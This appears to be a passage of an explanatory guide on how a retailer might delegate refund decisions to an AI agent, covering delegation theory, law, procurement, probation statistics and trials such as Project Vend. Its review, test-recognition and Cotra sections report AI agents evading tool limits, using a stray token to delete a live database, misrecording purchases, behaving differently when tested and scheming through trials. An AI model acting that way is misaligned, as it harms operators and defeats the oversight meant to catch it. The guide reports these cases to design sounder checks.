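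*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the cautious approach further. It considers a principal who doesn't know how likely each case is and wants to minimize the worst-case loss. If the principal knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias, it should use the rule designed for that limit, even if the bias depends on what the right choice is. The rule allows a default choice, forbids choices just above it, and then allows a range of choices whose ends the principal draws at random.

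By their formula, this rule reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when the bias is 0.5. When the bias is 0.1, it saves only about a hundredth of one per cent, so a retailer with a mildly generous agent has little reason to randomise its refund limits. An ordinary cap of 1 − *b* never loses more than *b*², the same maximum as for an unrestricted agent.

An AI system's bias may also change direction. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) considers an AI that may be biased on every problem, but not in any one direction overall. If the refund agent pays $10 too much half the time and $10 too little the other half, the $90 cap removes only half as much of the loss as before, and a minimum refund of $10 would make up the difference. A retailer that looked only at the average would find no bias and might conclude that it needed no limits.

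The model's agent always knows the right choice, but an AI agent can misread an order or believe a false story. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) addresses errors of belief as well as differences in values. A principal willing to delegate every possible decision must trust the agent's beliefs completely if the two share values, and needs near-perfect alignment if they don't. Few principals could meet either condition, but nobody has to delegate everything. The paper also finds that a capable agent with somewhat different values can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned but much less capable one. That supports judging each kind of decision separately.

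In Holmström's model, the agent's goals also differ only mildly from the principal's. *Friend or Foe* (2025) examines an AI that wants either to help its designer or to hurt them, and the designer can't tell which. A hostile AI has to keep its reports plausible to avoid detection, so the designer can limit the damage by restricting both what the AI knows and what it may do. This assumption is much more pessimistic than a bias toward generous refunds, and it is better suited to decisions that could cause very large losses, where even a small chance of hostility matters.

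Finally, the standard model covers only one decision. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that a principal who delegates two decisions can do better by linking them than by capping each one separately. In one of its examples, the best rule fixes the total and lets the agent decide how to divide it. An agent biased towards spending too much on everything may have no bias about how to divide a fixed budget, so the principal can use what the agent knows without letting it overspend. The retailer might set a monthly goodwill budget for the agent to divide between vouchers and free deliveries. This would work less well for refunds, because the amount the retailer owes its customers varies from month to month.

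### The effect on human effort

When an AI system takes over a decision, the people who used to make it may stop trying. Miller (2020), in an article from Stanford's business school, warned that giving AI too much authority can reduce human motivation. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem formally, with a principal who gives a decision either to an AI or to a person. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but a person who has a reason to make the effort can learn more about the options.

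In an invented example, a clerk can phone the warehouse to check a doubtful $50 claim. The clerk would pay $2 to avoid the call but gets $10 worth of satisfaction from stopping a false claim, and one doubtful claim in four is false. If the clerk has the final say, a call brings $2.50 of satisfaction on average, so it is worth making. If the AI has the final say and follows the clerk's advice only half the time, the average falls to $1.25 and the clerk doesn't call. The AI then has to spot every false claim without the warehouse's help to do as well as the clerk did, not counting the clerk's time.

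Athey and colleagues find that a principal who wants a person to put in effort is more likely to leave the decision with that person. Such a principal also invests less in making the AI reliable and may even adopt a biased one, because a clerk who knows that the AI makes mistakes has more reason to make their own inquiries.

The retailer can't learn from the model how much effort real clerks would withdraw. Lost effort also matters little on tasks where effort adds nothing, such as most complaint tags, and an employer could reward clerks directly for catching false claims. Still, the risk that clerks will try less hard is a reason to give them full responsibility for some claims, such as those over $100, instead of asking them for a second opinion on every claim.

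### Decisions that the law restricts or reserves

The law limits how much authority the retailer can give an AI system over some decisions. In the EU, the main restriction on automated decisions about individuals is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2016/679). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

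There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Although the article describes a right, Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains it in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* as a restriction on organisations, which may carry out such processing only under one of the exceptions.

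Paying a $50 refund is unlikely to affect anyone significantly enough to count. Refusing a refund the customer is legally owed, or closing an account, is more debatable. Refusing to let a customer pay in instalments after an automated credit check would be a much clearer case of a significant effect. The retailer can avoid much of the difficulty by giving every customer whose claim the agent rejects an easy way to reach staff who can reverse the decision.

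Article 22 was still in force in early December 2026, but it may change. The European Commission wants to make automated decisions easier. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that this would abandon a general ban. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, where the member governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's change to the article. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament was expected to settle its position in February. Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that.

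UK law is more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which mostly limit the prohibition to decisions that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, an organisation may rely on automation if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If a clerk confirmed every account closure without reading the file, that would probably not count as meaningful involvement, so the retailer can't assume that the "propose for approval" level takes a decision outside the rules.

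Company law reserves some decisions for the board of directors. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires the board to approve the annual accounts. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires the board to approve an ordinary merger agreement and requires every director to be a natural person. An AI system can draft the accounts or analyse the merger, but the directors have to make the decision.

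Many boards also keep a list of matters that only they may decide, often including legal settlements above a certain amount. The manager who buys the retailer's agent should check that list before writing a mandate, because a manager can't delegate authority that the board never gave them.

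## Choosing and trying out a system as one would an executive

Once the retailer has decided to delegate refunds, it has to choose a system and work out how far to trust it. It could treat the purchase like appointing an executive. In *Are You Buying AI*, a DATAVERSITY training session, the technology analyst Johna Till Johnson looks for AI counterparts to background checks, job descriptions, management responsibility and performance metrics.

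Comparing an AI agent to an executive is most useful where the usual way of buying software fails. A buyer can judge accounting software by a list of features because it does the same thing every time. No list captures an executive's judgement, and supervising every decision would lose most of the benefit of hiring one. Employers therefore collect several kinds of evidence before the appointment and hand over authority gradually afterwards. Buyers of AI agents face the same problem but have some advantages. A retailer, for example, can give five candidate systems the same 200 cases, repeat each case three times and record every action. The comparison is imperfect, for example because an AI system has no salary or reputation to lose, but the procedure doesn't depend on such incentives.

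| Step in hiring | Counterpart for an AI system | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Role description | A list of decisions, with a level of authority and a measure of success for each | Figures on how well staff do the job now |
| Interview | Tests built from the organisation's past cases | Results for each case, with oversteps counted separately |
| References | System cards, outside evaluations, incident records, other customers | Findings about the same model version in similar work |
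| Contract | Terms on versions, logs, audit, suspension and exit | Signed terms, and a trial of the log export and the off switch |
| Probation | Running without effect, then with approval, then within limits | A long enough clean record at each stage |
| Review | Regular checks of a random sample | Oversteps, costs and escalations since the last review |
| Dismissal | Removing access and returning to another way of working | A rehearsal in which staff take over |

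The retailer should write the role description before it sees any demonstrations, because sellers tend to demonstrate what their product does well. Open Contracting Partnership's *Planning and procurement strategy tips*, a guide for state and local governments, has a template that covers the problem, the objectives, the evaluation priorities, the risks and the measures of performance. For refunds, the measures might be the share of claims the agent settles correctly, how often it oversteps its mandate, how often it escalates needlessly and the cost per claim. The retailer should first measure its clerks in the same way, so that it can tell whether the agent does better. An agent that gets 2% of claims wrong would be an improvement if the clerks get 4% wrong.

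The description should include cost because many AI services charge by use, and human oversight adds to the bill. An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days bring fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days the charges for running Mona match or exceed the takings.

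### The interview

The retailer can build a good interview from its own closed cases. It should restore each case to how it looked when a clerk first opened it, without the later emails that give away the outcome. Two experienced clerks then separately write down which actions would be acceptable and which would exceed the mandate. They shouldn't simply copy what the original clerk did, because that may have been a mistake. If they disagree about a case, the mandate is probably unclear, and the retailer should fix it before testing a system.

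The agent works through the cases in a copy of the retailer's systems, with the tools and permissions it would have in the job but without moving real money. The scoring should count actions that exceed its authority separately from completed work, as in AuthorizationBench.

Cases in which the system should stop or ask are easy to leave out. The retailer's records mostly show claims it paid or refused, not the questions clerks asked across the desk. The retailer can ask its clerks to recall such cases, such as when a customer mentioned a lawyer, the courier's record contradicted the complaint, or somebody wanted the money on a different card. In a hypothetical set of 200 cases, 60 might require the system to stop or ask.

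An agent that escalated everything would pass all 60 cases, so each one needs a closely matched case in which the agent should go ahead, such as a $95 claim with the same details as a $105 claim. The retailer should also keep some cases from the seller, who might otherwise tune the product to them.

A test by the magazine *Fortune* shows what else to include. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo turned down requests for firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference.

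The retailer should therefore test its agent at the volume of its busiest day and score it from the payment records instead of the agent's own notes. Vendo also refused when a staff member asked it to shut down and hand control to a human. That may have been correct, since the staff member was a customer and not its principal. The refund agent's interview should include a stop order from a customer and one from the manager.

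### References

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) supplements the company's system cards by describing four kinds of misbehaviour by its model Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

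A retailer can turn such a reference into an interview question. If the model has found ways around technical limits before, the refund agent might split a $180 refund into two payments of $90 to stay under its $100 limit. The retailer can run a few test cases to see whether it does.

Reports like this are still references written by the developer for its own product. Anthropic left out some of the detail and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. System cards also describe a model, whereas the retailer is buying a product that adds instructions and tools to it. Qu and colleagues found that the product around a model can greatly change how often it oversteps.

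Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter a product, and they compare several models under the same conditions. The retailer should check whether they tested the version on offer, who paid them and whether the developer could hold back results. Incident records can show how a product fails but not how often, so the retailer also needs to talk to customers with a similar volume of work, including at least one that has stopped using the product. It can ask them how many oversteps they found, how they found them and how the seller reacted. Open Contracting Partnership's *Hacks for better AI procurement* adds that sellers should be able to explain in plain language what data they used and what success and failure look like; a seller that can't describe failure probably hasn't looked for it.

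### Contract terms that preserve control

Test results lose much of their value if the seller replaces the model a week later. The contract should keep the system stable for a useful period and let the retailer monitor it, stop it and end the agreement. The figures in this table are invented.

| Term | What the retailer might ask for |
|---|---|
| Fixed model version | The seller runs one named version and changes the model, instructions or tools only by agreement |
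| Notice of changes | 90 days' notice, with access to the new version for the last 60 |
| Access to logs | A searchable record of every action, its result and the model version, for two years |
| Audit | The right to test the system and inspect the seller's controls once a year and after any serious incident |
| Incident reporting | A report within 72 hours, covering similar failures at other customers |
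| Suspension | The power to halt any or all of the agent's actions at once, without the seller's consent or a penalty |
| Exit | Logs and settings in a usable format, a month's help with the handover, and deletion of the seller's copies |

A recent US government clause for AI contracts offers a model for some of this. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, introduced the clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

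In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's approach to model changes, which combines notice, access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs. With notice alone, the retailer would know when to expect a new model, but not whether that model stays within the $100 limit.

The March draft of the clause was broad. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, it counted logs and any "action produced by the AI System" as government data, which the government would own. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the draft would also have overridden the seller's own terms. After industry objected, GSA revised the draft to cover only large language models processing government data and to exempt those embedded in common commercial products, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks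 Feedback* describes.

Even the federal government had to narrow its demands, so a retailer is unlikely to get everything in the table. Logs and suspension are probably the terms to hold out for, because the retailer may need logs to discover an overstep and needs suspension to stop the next one. A fixed version is harder to secure for long, because developers retire old models.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes separate model clauses for AI. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, they cover both custom-built systems and sellers who use AI while providing another service. The law firm Mallesons notes that the clauses are optional and advises agencies to include at least the ones on notification of AI use. The retailer also has an interest in being notified, since its courier or call centre might start using an agent to deal with its customers. Mallesons also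 warns that suppliers may not yet keep records that an auditor could check, so a right to audit should come with a duty to keep such records.

### Probation in three stages

During the first stage, the agent reads each real claim and records what it would do, but its answer has no effect. A clerk decides the claim without seeing that answer, and the retailer then compares the two decisions. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that large companies should let an AI run a shadow copy of the whole business to see where the AI fails. Shadowing one job is cheaper, and the results are easier to interpret.

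The agent's permissions should prevent it from paying anyone during this stage, because an instruction not to act may fail, as Yue's did. A shadow trial can't show how the agent handles the consequences of its own actions. If it would have asked a customer for a photograph of the lamp, the customer never receives the question, so nobody learns what the agent would have done with the reply.

In the next stage, the agent fills in real refund forms and messages real customers, but a clerk approves each action before it takes effect. The retailer should record every change the clerk makes, because a refund that needed correcting shouldn't count as a success for the agent.

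After that, the agent can act alone within limits. The retailer might start by letting it approve claims up to $25, set the same maximum in the payment software, and raise both limits to $100 if the record stays clean. Somebody still has to check the refunds against the mandate, because otherwise the record may look clean only because nobody checked.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has a probability *p* of overstepping on each refund, independently of the others. The chance of *n* refunds without an overstep is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 refunds without an overstep is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it is lower if *p* is higher. So 300 refunds without an overstep support a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence.

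The number *n* needed for any other rate *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*p*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Rate to rule out | Clean refunds needed | Time at 60 a day | Oversteps a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 days | 18 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 days | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 500 days | 0.18 |

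Five days of refunds without an overstep therefore don't rule out a rate of nearly 18 oversteps a month. That rate may be tolerable for $25 refunds, but not for closing accounts.

The 95% confidence level means that a bad agent would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on what the retailer knew beforehand. The retailer should also fix the number of trials in advance, because if it restarts the count after every overstep until it gets 300 clean refunds in a row, even a bad agent will eventually pass. One overstep in 300 refunds raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the retailer would need 473 refunds with only one overstep to rule out a rate of 1%.

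The calculation assumes independent trials. If 250 of the 300 claims concern the same faulty lamp, the retailer has learned a lot about one kind of claim and little about the rest. Repeating 100 test cases three times doesn't produce 300 independent trials either, because agents often fail the same case repeatedly, as Zhang and colleagues found.

Easy cases weaken the evidence further. Suppose again that one refund in twenty tempts the agent to overstep. A sample of 300 refunds then contains only 15 tempting ones, and 15 clean results rule out only rates above about 18% (1 − 0.05^(1/15)) on tempting claims. The overall rate is low as long as such claims stay rare. But if a gang of fraudsters made half of all claims tempting, the agent could overstep on 9% of all claims without contradicting its record. This is a good reason to fill the interview with difficult cases instead of waiting for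 them to appear during probation.

#### When the record stops counting

A clean record applies only to the model, instructions, tools, permissions and mix of cases that produced it, so Yue's weeks of clean trials on a test inbox were a poor guide to performance on her real one. The refund agent's record would no longer apply after a new model version, access to a new payment tool, a change in how it stores memories, or expansion to another country. The same might be true after a holiday sale, which could bring in more unfamiliar claims.

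After each change, the retailer can rerun the interview in a few hours. That may be enough for a small correction to the returns policy. After a change of model, the retailer should also go back to running the agent without letting its decisions take effect, and start a new count. The old record is still some reason for optimism, but the 95% figure no longer applies.

If the seller updates the model often, the retailer may be unable to gather strong evidence about any one version. At 60 refunds a day, a seller who replaces the model every month gives the retailer about 1,800 refunds per version to test, far fewer than the 3,000 it needs to rule out a rate of 0.1%. The seller would have to keep a version unchanged for at least 50 days for the retailer to finish the test, and longer for the test to be worthwhile. The logs should show the model version for each refund so that the retailer can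 spot unannounced changes.

### Review and dismissal

After probation, the retailer should regularly check a random sample of refunds and decide whether to raise, keep or reduce the agent's authority. It should look for what the agent failed to do as well as for mistakes in what it did. Luna, an agent that manages a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs, wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months, but recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to look up its own rules. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A reviewer who read only a log of Luna's actions might have found nothing wrong.

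The retailer should also decide in advance what would lead it to dismiss the agent, such as any attempt by the agent to hide that it exceeded its authority. Dismissing the agent means cancelling its passwords and payment access, exporting the logs and giving its open claims to somebody else. Starbucks dropped an AI inventory system nine months after deploying it, following reports that it miscounted stock and slowed down baristas (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). A company can drop a system quickly only if it has another way to get the work done, so the retailer should keep enough clerks who know how to handle refunds, or a second system ready to run.

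### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't reach the outside world.

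Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful items, but it ran the shop poorly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and let staff talk it into discounts and free goods. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. At one point it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

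Most of these were bad decisions that Claudius was authorised to make. It controlled the prices, and the published excerpt from its instructions contains no rule on discounts, so checking only whether it exceeded its authority would have missed most of the losses. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

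Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, which used newer models and added customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a human checked every purchase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counted mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. For example, Claudius had to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either.

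Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, with much less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A retailer that wants one AI system to supervise another should therefore be wary of using the same model for both.

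Claudius also began to exceed its authority. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until somebody told it that it couldn't employ people. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids. Anthropic concluded that the agent was still not quite ready for other workplaces. When the two companies tried it in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, it soon fell for manipulation, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

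By June 2026, Petersson was telling *Fortune* that he didn't think humans could do much better at running the vending machine. His company built it, so this is not an independent judgement, and success there has not carried over to bigger jobs. Luna had $100,000 and a company card, but by August its shop had not made a profit. Willison (2026) noted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

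*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial of newer models that began on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All fifteen businesses lost money, according to the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 and made 11 of the 12 sales. Many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours, and ranking agents by their losses over so short a time favours whichever spends the least.

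## Where the comparison with hiring an executive fails

Hiring is a good model for choosing an AI agent, but a poorer one for keeping it within its limits afterwards. An employer can leave a lot unsaid and unchecked because an executive has something to lose and already knows how people behave at work. The retailer can't count on either with its refund agent, although software has some advantages that no executive has.

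### Stakes, norms and copies

An executive who oversteps may lose their salary and reputation. Company directors also have legal duties of loyalty and care, and a British court can ban an unfit director from running companies for up to 15 years.

Employers can get by with very little checking because employees have a job to lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk could pocket $500 by faking a refund, that the retailer audits 2% of refunds, and that a clerk who got caught would lose a job worth $50,000. The expected penalty is $1,000, twice the gain, so the audit should deter a clerk who cares only about money. An AI agent has no job to lose, so the same audit would not deter it. The retailer could still use the audit to estimate how often the agent goes wrong, but 98% of the bad refunds would go out unexamined. Telling the agent about the audit might make it more careful, as any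 other instruction might, but this would give the retailer much less influence than it has over a clerk.

On the other hand, the agent has no use for the $500. Personal stakes can also lead people to make bad decisions, as when a sales bonus encourages a manager to ship goods that nobody ordered.

Executives also know many things that nobody has told them. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, reports that the investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. A human assistant might have booked a table too, but one who had worked for Yeh for a year would have had some idea whether he'd mind.

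AI models learn many norms from their training text, which is probably why Vendo refused to buy firearms, but they lack knowledge of a particular workplace. An executive learns over months that the founder hates discounts, or that requests the marketing department calls urgent rarely are. The refund agent has only the information in its instructions, its memory files and the claim it is handling.

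Unlike different human managers, copies of one agent share the same blind spots, so a second opinion from a copy is less useful than it seems. If each of two reviewers misses a bad refund with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, both reviewers miss 1% of bad refunds if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always make the same mistakes. Claudius and its AI manager, Seymour Cash, seem to have been closer to making the same mistakes than to making independent ones.

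A fraudster who finds wording that fools the refund agent can try it on every shop that uses the same model, whereas a con artist who fools one executive has to start again with the next. Corrections spread just as easily, because once the retailer fixes the instructions, every copy has the fix.

### What software does better

The retailer can rerun an agent on the same cases with a slightly different mandate, which no employer can do with an executive's first year, and so learn things about the mandate that it couldn't learn from staff. Suppose the agent oversteps in 4% of difficult test cases and the retailer hopes that a clearer sentence would halve the rate. It needs about 1,140 independent cases with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. An agent could work through them overnight. Clerks handling 60 refunds a day would take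 19 days with each wording, and would still remember the first when they started on the second.

Software can also record everything an agent does, whereas an executive's phone calls and lunches leave no record. But somebody has to set up the log and read it. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, which promotes AI governance, put senior executives through a simulated crisis at an invented company whose audit trails were too thin for them to reconstruct what an agent had done. Vogel also cites the security firm Manifold's public list of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. Half took 70 days or more to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. A list of publicly known incidents may leave out many that controls caught early and companies fixed quietly, so these figures probably make controls look worse than they are.

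The retailer can also restore last week's instructions in minutes, whereas it can't correct an executive's bad habits that quickly. However, rolling back an agent doesn't undo its actions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. In about nine seconds, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database, along with the backups.

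### Candidates that recognise a test

An interview is informative only if the candidate behaves similarly on the job. Human candidates know they are being interviewed, so employers also call former colleagues, who saw the candidate on ordinary days. Tests of an AI agent have the same weakness if the model can distinguish a test from real work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported increased signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

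Running more tests doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent oversteps at rate *j* on the job and at rate *t* in tests it recognises, and that it recognises a share *r* of tests. If it treats the remaining tests like real work, the retailer will measure a rate of *rt* + (1 − *r*)*j*. An agent that oversteps in 10% of real cases, recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those will appear to overstep in only 2%. Running thousands of tests would make that estimate very precise, but it would still be a fifth of the true rate. The retailer can't correct for the error because it doesn't know *r*.

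The test may also make an agent look worse than it is, if the agent concludes that the payments are fake and handles them carelessly.

The retailer can remove some of the clues that suggest a test, such as customers called John Doe, order dates in the future and 200 claims that arrive in numerical order. This is another reason to build the interview from real closed cases. Running the agent on live claims without letting it pay anyone is better still. Checking a random sample of refunds after the agent has paid them gives the best evidence, because nothing in a claim then reveals whether anyone will check it.

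### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes an employer in a much worse position than the retailer. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire somebody to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child sees no résumés or references and must choose using whatever interview or work trial they can invent. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or "schemers", who want the company for themselves.

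Cotra considers several ways the child could choose, and all of them can fail. The child could ask every applicant for a business strategy, but can't tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. If the child picks whoever makes the same decisions the child would, the company will be run on an eight-year-old's judgement. A long trial run doesn't help much, because a schemer can behave well until it ends.

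The story is about how developers train models rather than how customers buy them. The child stands for the developer, and the hiring process stands for training, which searches through a vast number of possible models for one that scores well. Developers judge the result mainly by its outward behaviour. The argument depends on a large gap in ability, since the applicants understand the child's tests better than the child does.

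That gap is much smaller when a retailer buys a refund agent. An experienced clerk can judge whether the agent handled a claim properly. The retailer can also talk to the vendor's other customers and set its payment software to refuse refunds above $100. If it chooses badly, it can go back to clerks, whereas the child may be penniless before noticing the mistake.

The analogy fits better when buyers can't judge the work. A shop owner who lets an agent file taxes in a foreign country, or write the code that protects customers' card details, may be no better than the child in the analogy at telling good work from work that only looks good. More capable models will put more buyers in that position. These buyers can pay an expert to check the results, or limit the agent's authority.

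Sycophants are a more immediate concern for the retailer than schemers. If the retailer judges the agent by customer ratings, an agent that pays weak claims will do well even if it has no hidden plan. Scoring refunds against the mandate removes the reward for paying weak claims.

Many of the more optimistic researchers Cotra describes doubt that advanced models will have long-term goals at all, and think the analogy treats software too much like people. They also expect training to find honest models fairly easily, and developers to be able to practise on weaker systems first. Pessimists answer that pursuing long-term goals is a natural way to do well at complex tasks, and that developers will have few chances to practise dealing with deliberate deception. The retailer doesn't have to settle this argument, because a $100 limit in the payment software holds whichever side is right.

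Holden Karnofsky, who published Cotra's essay on his blog, later suggested some ways the child could deal with this problem in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. The child might learn to read the applicants' minds, much as researchers hope to understand a model by studying what happens inside it, or might get the applicants to criticise one another. The child could also limit what the person hired can do or know, which is the most practical option for a retailer.

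Karnofsky also describes a "King Lear problem", after the king who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters. People who behave well while somebody has power over them may behave differently once they have the power. The retailer faces a mild version of this problem when it raises the agent's limit. The agent had little opportunity to do harm under a $25 limit, so its clean record is weaker evidence of how it would behave with control of the whole refund budget.

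### Corporations that nobody controls well

Comparing an AI agent to an executive can also make executives seem better controlled than they are. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, Tim O'Reilly (2023) argues that companies already pursue the wrong goal. He borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" and says that society has given them one overriding command, to increase profits. His examples include fossil fuel companies that deny climate change and Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied to limit warnings about its risks.

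All these companies had human executives and boards who were supposed to restrain them. O'Reilly thinks the executives and boards failed because companies pay them in stock options, which gives them the same goal as the company. Adding environmental and social targets has had little effect while the main goal has stayed the same.

O'Reilly's proposals come from company law and accounting. Developers of powerful models would have to register them, follow a set of best practices, disclose how they manage their systems and submit to regular audits. But large companies already have to register, publish accounts and hire auditors, and by his own account this didn't prevent the failures he describes. He would presumably reply that the objective has to change first, since he sees little hope of building AI that serves people while its makers serve only profit. His examples are also all failures,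 so they show that human oversight can fail badly but not how often it does.

His point about pay is useful on a smaller scale. If the manager who oversees the refund agent gets a bonus for cutting the cost of customer service, that manager has a reason to raise the agent's limits early and little reason to look for bad refunds. The retailer should give the job to somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the agent's figures, or at least have somebody else check the sample.

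### The supplier's influence after the sale

The supplier of an AI agent may be able to change the agent's judgement overnight, a power no former employer has over an executive. How much influence a supplier keeps is a main point of dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the first, and that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible in the second. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the department had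 other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. There were two designations, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts because, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), they rest on different statutes.

The department's argument was about control. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He warned of hidden biases and back doors, and of the model degrading as Anthropic introduced new data. He also objected that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic said officials would have to call the company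 in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

Anthropic answered that it had no means of interfering. The court in California found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and can't see what officials type into it. The model doesn't change by itself. Anthropic can update it only by training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before using. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

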